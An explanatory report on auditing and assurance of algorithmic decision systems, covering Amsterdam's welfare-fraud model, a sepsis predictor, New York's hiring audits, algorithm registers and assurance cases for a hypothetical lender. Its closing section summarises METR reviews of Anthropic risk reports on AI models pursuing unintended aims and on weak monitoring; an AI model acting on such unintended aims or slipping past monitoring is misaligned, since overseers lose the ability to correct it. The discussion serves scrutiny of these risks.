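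Liashkov and colleagues use a version of the batch rule. Their software takes up to 64 applicants from each batch, rescores them one at a time, and flags the model if any score changes. The Government Analysis Function more generally recommends considering automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, especially if a model makes regular decisions.

The lender also has to decide whether each rule is right. If borrowers with very high incomes do miss more payments, an accurate model could break the income rule. The lender might still enforce the rule and accept slightly worse predictions, because it doesn't want to tell someone that she was refused a loan because she got a pay rise.

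Tests like these would miss the −1 bug, because the score still rises with income and falls with each missed payment (450 for a count of −1, 390 for 0 and 330 for 1). The lender would need to test another rule to expose the bug, that an applicant with an unknown payment record never scores higher than the same applicant with a clean one.

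## Audits of systems in use and surveys of the organisations that run them

A lender can run every check on its data and code without publishing any of the results. Outsiders rarely get enough access to repeat those checks on a working system, but Amsterdam gave journalists that access to Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications.

### The safeguards behind Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted a model that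 would send fewer people to the investigators and be right more often. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam took most of the precautions experts recommend. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model that matched an opaque one on census data. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

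Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes benefit recipients, led the city to drop several features, including age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

None of these reviews fixed a weakness in the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

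### Four measures of the same bias

Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model that show how much the measure of fairness affects whether the model is judged fair.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
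| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

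No adjustment could have equalised all four rows, because the share of sound applications differed between the groups. The table implies that it was about 53% among Dutch applicants and 40% among non-Dutch applicants. If the city had adjusted the model to wrongly flag exactly 15% of each group, it would still have flagged 15 ÷ 53, or 28%, of the Dutch applicants with sound applications and 15 ÷ 40, or about 37%, of the non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who had made no mistakes would still have been more likely to be investigated. The 53% and 40% figures also rest on the judgement of city staff, so they may be biased too.

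The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating, and more weight to cases in which such a person had not needed it. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups in how often people were wrongly flagged. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the model became even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents compared with other people.

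### Why Amsterdam stopped

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, so the bias had reversed. The model also led to more investigations than before, but these were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

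The model learned from data in which most people needed investigating, so its threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. This plausibly explains the extra investigations, and a higher threshold could have prevented them. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

In the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers for three months, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. It could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers. Our lender could introduce a new formula this way, keeping the old one for half of its applicants until it had compared the results.

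The failed Smart Check pilot is good evidence that approvals and a bias test on last year's applications are not enough, because the city discovered the new bias only by continuing to measure after launch. The pilot doesn't prove that a fair welfare algorithm is impossible, although it is sometimes cited as proof. Critics such as Amnesty International think governments should keep AI out of these decisions, but one failed pilot can't establish that either.

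Privacy law also limited the outside audit. The city couldn't hand over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't reproduce its original division into training and test data, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

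Access also determined which system the journalists could study closely. Amsterdam agreed to their request immediately, but similar material elsewhere had taken more than a year to obtain. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's failure is well documented because the city looked for problems and let others do the same, not necessarily because its model was worse than the ones nobody tested.

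### Testing a vendor's claim about sepsis

Amsterdam built its own model, but many organisations buy one and rely on the seller's account of how well it works. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, sold a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC of 76% to 83% (guessing scores 50% on this ranking measure).

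In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

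Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which could explain part of the gap. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figure when it bought the model could not have known how much this mattered without running its own test.

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. Epic changed the definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The dependence on antibiotic orders mattered because the older model had partly been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Fahad Kamran and colleagues showed this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using Michigan records from before the new version. The AUC was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital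 stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

These results come from one hospital system, so they don't measure the accuracy of the version another hospital uses today. A lender that buys a credit score has the same problem and should compare the score with its own borrowers' repayment records.

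### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were likely making solely automated decisions, which trigger extra legal safeguards. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers had thought their tools only supported human decisions.

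An employer could easily make this mistake. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications and invites ten people to interview. The recruiter makes a real decision about those 50, but software alone has rejected the other 950, who may never learn that nobody read their applications. The ICO therefore expects employers who include meaningful human involvement to apply it to every candidate at the same stage.

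The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. Thirty volunteers can't show what proportion of British employers make the same mistake. Employers with something to hide had good reason to stay away, so the group may have been more careful than average. The finding is still valuable because these employers hadn't noticed the problem, and a questionnaire that only asked whether they made solely automated decisions would have recorded many wrong answers.

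### What financial firms know about their AI

The largest recurring British survey on the subject relies on firms' own assessments of their understanding. In the 2024 edition, 46% of financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% a complete one, according to Tech Monitor. Understanding was weakest where firms relied on systems from outside suppliers. Nobody tested whether the 34% understood their systems as well as they said, and in the FCA's experiment with refusal letters, feeling well informed was a poor guide to actual understanding.

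The newest edition is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. If firms still understand outside systems least, they now have the poorest understanding of more than half of the systems they rate as highly important. About a third of respondents said that limited transparency held back their use of outside systems.

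The survey also found that 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Amsterdam would not have discovered its model's new bias without that kind of monitoring.

These percentages cover all AI, including coding assistants and office tools, so a firm without monitoring isn't necessarily failing to monitor a lending model. The regulators also caution against comparing editions of the survey directly, because the respondents and the scope have changed. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole industry.

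### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to require disclosure by law. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because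 a missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has classified it as exempt, or is ignoring the law.

The ICO's findings suggest that honest mistakes could also be common. An employer that wrongly believed its software only advised recruiters would conclude it had nothing to publish.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching produced 116 audits from 31 organisations. Each audit reports an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though New York's law sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below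 0.8.

The true figure could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Let $a_{\text{app}}$ be the number of known applicants from a group, $a_{\text{sel}}$ the number selected and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie in the range

$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}}+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{a_{\text{sel}}+x}{a_{\text{app}}+x}$$

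In the example, suppose 40 more applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.21. By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%.

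Some audits revealed very little about the tool in use. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. It also allows test data when there are too few real records. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data, and some auditors had generated the scores at random, so their audits couldn't detect bias in the hiring tool.

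Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line; 75% of the calls never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

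Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city found those 32 companies through published research on employers that had posted audits. The review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted most of the recommendations but refused to investigate why it received so few complaints. The complaints line misdirected most test calls, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

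### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms that their agencies use. Britain's algorithmic transparency records describe what a tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. Government policy, though not law, has required central departments to publish these records since February 2024. By January 2025 there were only 33, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025).

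Nobody can calculate what share of systems that represents without a complete list. The charity Public Law Project began compiling its own list from information requests and published documents. The list covered more than 40 tools when it launched in February 2023, while the government had published fewer than ten records.

The Netherlands has a better estimate of what is missing, because its Court of Audit asked agencies directly. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it reported that 70 organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. The agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. These figures leave out any system that an agency forgot or chose not to mention. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson told Route Fifty that the March 2026 report contained a record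 number. That could reflect better reporting or greater use of AI.

A register entry can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, states the project's aim and names three impact and ethics assessments. It gives an end date of September 2023 but no start date. A journalist could use the entry to request the assessments, but a rejected applicant would learn very little from it about her own case.

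There is hardly any evidence on how many people read such entries or act on them. The closest evidence is about New York's hiring law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits the law requires. Researchers, lawyers and journalists are more likely to read entries, and an entry that helps one of them expose a fault could benefit thousands of people who never see it.

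### The case for stronger duties

Public Law Project wants Parliament to require the British records by law. Its main argument is that people can't challenge a system they don't know exists. The small number of records in the first year supports its view that a policy alone is too weak.

Privacy International, another British charity, has concentrated on a Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases. It spent about a year obtaining documents under freedom of information law, and released them in 2024. The documents showed that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but only had to click a button to accept one. That design encourages reviewers to agree with the software. A short register entry saying that "officials make the final decision" would have been accurate but would have concealed this problem. The charity also objected that people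 were not specifically told when the tool had processed their case.

The Home Office had resisted disclosing more, arguing that people could use the details to get around immigration controls. This concern is reasonable for some tools. If fraudsters know that having several addresses raises their score, they can register only one. But it doesn't justify hiding a tool's existence, its error rates or how staff override it. Amsterdam handed over its documentation and code for a fraud model before the pilot began.

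Cost is a better argument against making every organisation publish everything. A full bias audit of a tool that sorts office mail would waste money that an agency could spend on testing a benefits model. In New York, an audit that reveals a disparity could also help someone sue the employer. Wright and colleagues calculate the maximum fine for one continuous violation at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, which gives employers a reason not to publish an audit.

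Vendors usually object that publication would expose trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measures that largely avoid this problem, such as a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with old versions kept online. None of these measures requires a company to publish its code. Deeper checks could follow Amsterdam's arrangement, in which the auditors wrote the tests and the city ran them on its own computers and released only totals. A lender could likewise run a regulator's tests on its formula and its applicants' records, although the regulator would also need to inspect a sample of the original files to make sure the totals were genuine.

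## How evidence on data, code and oversight is combined into a case for a system

A regulator that has run its own tests on a lender's records still has to decide what the results together show about the system. It can do this with an assurance case, which breaks a top-level claim about the system into sub-claims and sets out the evidence for each one, along with any remaining doubts. Engineers have long written such cases, usually called safety cases, for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

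### A case for the credit formula

Our lender's top claim is that it refuses only applicants whose risk exceeds its limit, within a stated error rate. To make this testable, the lender has to commit to figures for both the limit and the error rate. Suppose the limit is a 15% chance of missing a payment within a year, and the lender allows at most 500 wrong refusals per 10,000 applicants who score below 380. A refusal is wrong if people with the applicant's true features miss a payment no more than 15% of the time.

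The lender's policy allows it to refuse everyone with a 20% risk of missing a payment, even though four out of five of them would have paid on time. The lender therefore isn't claiming that everyone it refuses would have missed a payment.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: a missed payment is the right target, and staff use the score only for personal loans | Lending policy, a survey of borrowers about hardship, a list of every use of the score | Some borrowers pay the loan by skipping rent |
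| Data: wrong entries cause few wrong refusals | A random sample of refused applicants who check their own entries | Some people don't reply |
| Code: the software calculates the formula correctly | Unit and end-to-end tests, a comparison of old and new code | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Performance: the formula estimates risk well for every group | Repayments by recent borrowers, including a few whom the lender would normally refuse | Small groups give uncertain results |
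| Human review: caseworkers correct a known share of errors | Planted errors | Caseworkers may miss other kinds of error |
| Complaints: a person with a good objection gets the decision reversed | Test complaints, reversal rates, response times | Many people never complain |
| Monitoring: the lender notices when any of this stops being true | Monthly checks, alarms that staff have deliberately set off | Missed payments can take a year to appear |

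The performance sub-claim is hard to support because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have paid. To find out, it could approve a random sample of them. If it lends to 400 such applicants who scored between 360 and 379, and 88 of them miss a payment, the estimated rate of missed payments is 22%, give or take about four points. That is above the 15% limit, but it is an average, and the 400 might include self-employed people with a risk of 10%, whom the lender should have been approving.

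An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If the formula is wrong for 2% of 9,000 refused applicants with full credit files and 12% of 1,000 with thin files, the overall rate is 3%. The lender should therefore state an error rate for each group.

### How one weak sub-claim undermines the top claim

Suppose the evidence supports the following limits for every 10,000 applicants who score below 380. Wrong entries cause at most 300 wrong refusals, bad estimates cause 300, and software faults cause 50. Caseworkers then correct at least 30% of these errors. If $N$ is the number of applicants, each $e$ is an error rate and $c$ is the share that caseworkers correct, the number of wrong refusals left is at most

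$$N\,(e_{\text{data}} + e_{\text{formula}} + e_{\text{code}})(1-c) = 10{,}000 \times 0.065 \times 0.7 = 455$$

This is within the 500 that the lender accepts. But suppose the lender estimated the 300 by comparing its files with the credit agency's. That comparison can't reveal a debt that the agency has filed under the wrong person. If wrong entries actually cause 800 wrong refusals, 560 are left after review. That is over the limit even if the formula and code are perfect, so more software testing can't make the top claim true.

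The same reasoning limits how confident the lender can be. If the argument needs all seven sub-claims, then

$$P(\text{all seven hold}) \leq \min_i P(\text{sub-claim } i \text{ holds})$$

A lender that is 99% sure of six sub-claims and 50% sure of the seventh can be at most 50% sure that its argument works. The top claim might still be true, but the case wouldn't have established it.

### Checks that share a flaw

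The figure of 455 also assumes that caseworkers catch wrong entries as often as other errors. If they see only the credit report, they will probably catch none of the 300 refusals caused by a stranger's debt or a similar mistake. That would leave 300 + (0.7 × 350) = 545, which is over the limit. Even if the lender measured the 30% accurately, it could be wrong to apply it here, because a careful reader could find the planted errors.

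Adding more checks on the files doesn't help catch a type of error that all of them miss. If 10% of wrong entries are debts filed under the wrong person, and none of the checks can detect those, at least 10% of wrong entries will get through however many checks the lender adds. An AI that writes code and an AI that tests it may also miss the same errors.

Hiring an outside company doesn't necessarily solve this. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, defines an independent checker as one with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet this definition and still miss the same errors because they use the same AI model or training data. An auditor who tests our formula against the lender's repayment records would meet the definition, but would still count a late bank transfer as a missed payment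 wherever the lender had wrongly recorded it as one. The Federal Reserve similarly recommends that banks assess the combined risk from models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods.

### What explanations add to the case

A letter that lists the entries behind a refusal supports the data sub-claim, as long as the lender asks a sample of people to check their entries and follows up with those who don't reply. The letter also supports the complaints sub-claim because it gives people something specific to dispute.

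An exact breakdown of the score also helps testers find errors in the code. A tester who knows the formula will see at once that something is wrong if the breakdown shows that our applicant lost half a point for using 50% of her credit limit. Explanations can also expose a feature that shouldn't be in the model, such as citizenship in the Dutch childcare system, and so help show whether the model suits its purpose.

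But explanations can't support the performance sub-claim, because even accurate letters only describe the model's calculations and contain no data on whether people repaid. Explanations also can't establish that a missed payment is the right target, or that 15% is the right limit. They don't show that caseworkers catch errors either, since a caseworker can read a clear explanation and agree with a bad decision.

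A lender with a complex model would need an eighth sub-claim, that its explanations are faithful to the model. If a post-hoc method leaves out the entry that decided an application, the applicant won't know to check it, and her failure to dispute it will look like evidence that her data are correct.

### What the main frameworks require

The closest framework to the case above is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021 for machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers fill in a template argument and attach the evidence. They are also expected to keep the data for final verification away from the team that trains the model. A lender could adapt the method by using its limit on wrong refusals as the requirement,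 but the templates are written for systems whose failures cause physical harm, so the lender would need to add material on complaints and discrimination.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and a process for correcting problems. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model, so our lender could hold one while its software treated an unknown number of missed payments as −1.

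US regulators issued model-risk guidance for banks in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including a 1997 guide for examining credit scoring models. The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. It recommends validation before first use, or tighter controls if an urgent business need means the bank can't wait. Regulators also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

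The guidance has large gaps. It doesn't treat simple arithmetic or fixed rules without a statistical basis as models, so it probably wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's division by 26. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to request information about both. KPMG adds that the guidance isn't enforceable, but the regulators can still criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

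Britain is trying to build a market of outside assurance companies. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap that included a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, work on what information companies should give them, and an £11 million innovation fund. These plans cover who carries out an assessment and what they can see, but don't set an acceptable error rate for a credit model or a benefits system.

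### How the choice of tests changes the result

All these frameworks leave the choice of tests largely to the organisation, and that choice can change what the evidence seems to show. Yorke (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond accuracy* by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke then compared the model's answers with existing labels from human coders. Public bodies increasingly rely on AI for this kind of work, such as finding the main themes in consultation responses.

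Yorke used eight reasonable configurations of the same model, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. All eight matched the human labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But different configurations gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions. In one question, an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five configurations labelled it law and crime, and three labelled it social welfare.

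Some of this variation was noise, because pairs of runs with identical settings disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. Each alternative configuration disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. For another 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen. Because all eight used the same model, their agreement was weak evidence that a label was right.

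Yorke then kept only the questions on which all eight agreed. The default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A supplier could advertise the higher figure, and a buyer who didn't ask about the excluded questions would think the product was better than it is.

Configuration also affected which cases would reach a human reviewer. Yorke tested a rule that flags any answer with a confidence score below 0.99:

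| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the human labels | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Answers flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Matches among answers not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |

On these figures, about 240 of the default configuration's 365 mismatches would have reached a reviewer. With step-by-step reasoning, there were roughly 378 mismatches, but the rule would have flagged only about 11 answers in total. An organisation using either configuration could truthfully state that a person reviews every answer below the threshold.

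This result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The program read the confidence score at one point in the model's output. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score might have measured something other than confidence in that answer. A public body could make the same mistake, and would find it only by checking whether its rule flags incorrect answers.

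Yorke describes the experiment as exploratory. It covers one task and one model, and no reviewers took part. The human labels are judgements and may be wrong. Yorke ran 17 configurations but could analyse only eight, because the raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment holding them was deleted. The repeated runs took place five months after the others, so part of the apparent effect of configuration may be due to a change in OpenAI's model. The study doesn't show that any public body made a worse decision.

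Yorke compared the results with 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services. Both sets call for testing and human oversight. British guidance recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems. But the documents don't consistently require organisations to report how many individual answers change or which cases they excluded from a test. Yorke did not study whether organisations comply with the documents.

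The paper proposes a short assurance record that would make these choices visible. It would list the system's intended use, the exact version and configuration tested, any excluded cases, the rule for sending answers to a reviewer, the person responsible for the assessment, and any untested properties. Yorke hasn't tested whether such a record would improve scrutiny, but it would take little work to produce. Our lender needs one less because its formula always gives the same score for the same inputs. If the lender began using a language model to read payslips, it should record the configuration and repeat its tests whenever the configuration changed.

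### Cases written to reach a set conclusion

An organisation can produce all these documents after it has decided that its system is good enough. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case should have found the design flaws behind the fire, but they missed them, and an outside adviser approved their work. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had treated the case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of successful flying was safe anyway.

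AI assurance is open to the same failure because the organisation usually chooses the claim, the evidence and the doubts it mentions. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems also assess their own compliance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" companies that develop the most advanced AI is premature, because they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This more basic objection is weaker for our lender, because borrowers' repayments can prove its claim wrong within a year or so, but it would apply to a lender that claimed only that it used AI "responsibly".

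One reply is that outsiders can review the case. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has recently published reviews of this kind. It examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). The argument has eight main claims, some with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. It is a real assurance case, though on a very different subject from credit.

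In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion as a best guess but not with much of its argument. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based partly on examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

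The difference matters because a conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities may stop being true when the next model is more capable. Our lender could be in a similar position if most of its refusals were right only because most applicants' cases were easy. Its error rate would then rise if it started lending to people with unusual incomes, even if its formula and checks stayed the same.

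An outside reader can also catch plain mistakes. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the evidence presented, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

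These reviews depended on what Anthropic allowed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. METR's reviewers had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to rely on its account of the missing evidence. A regulator reviewing a lender should therefore have the power to publish its findings without the lender's consent.

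Another reply is that an organisation can commit in advance to conditions under which it will withdraw its claim. Our lender might promise to stop automatic refusals if more than 5% of a monthly sample are found to be wrong, or if a data supplier changes its format without notice. Somebody other than the lender should judge whether either condition has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies can also change their thresholds, and Anthropic lists an updated one for automated AI research among the recent changes to its safety policy. Such a change may be reasonable, but the case should give the old and new thresholds and the reason for the change.

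Incident records make it harder to keep defending a claim that has failed. The lender should file every confirmed error under the sub-claim it contradicts, so that staff don't treat errors as isolated cases, as the Robodebt officials did. Suppose the lender claims that wrong entries cause at most 300 of its 10,000 refusals a year, or about 25 a month. If complaints alone reveal 40 such refusals in one month, the lender should suspend the claim and look for the cause.
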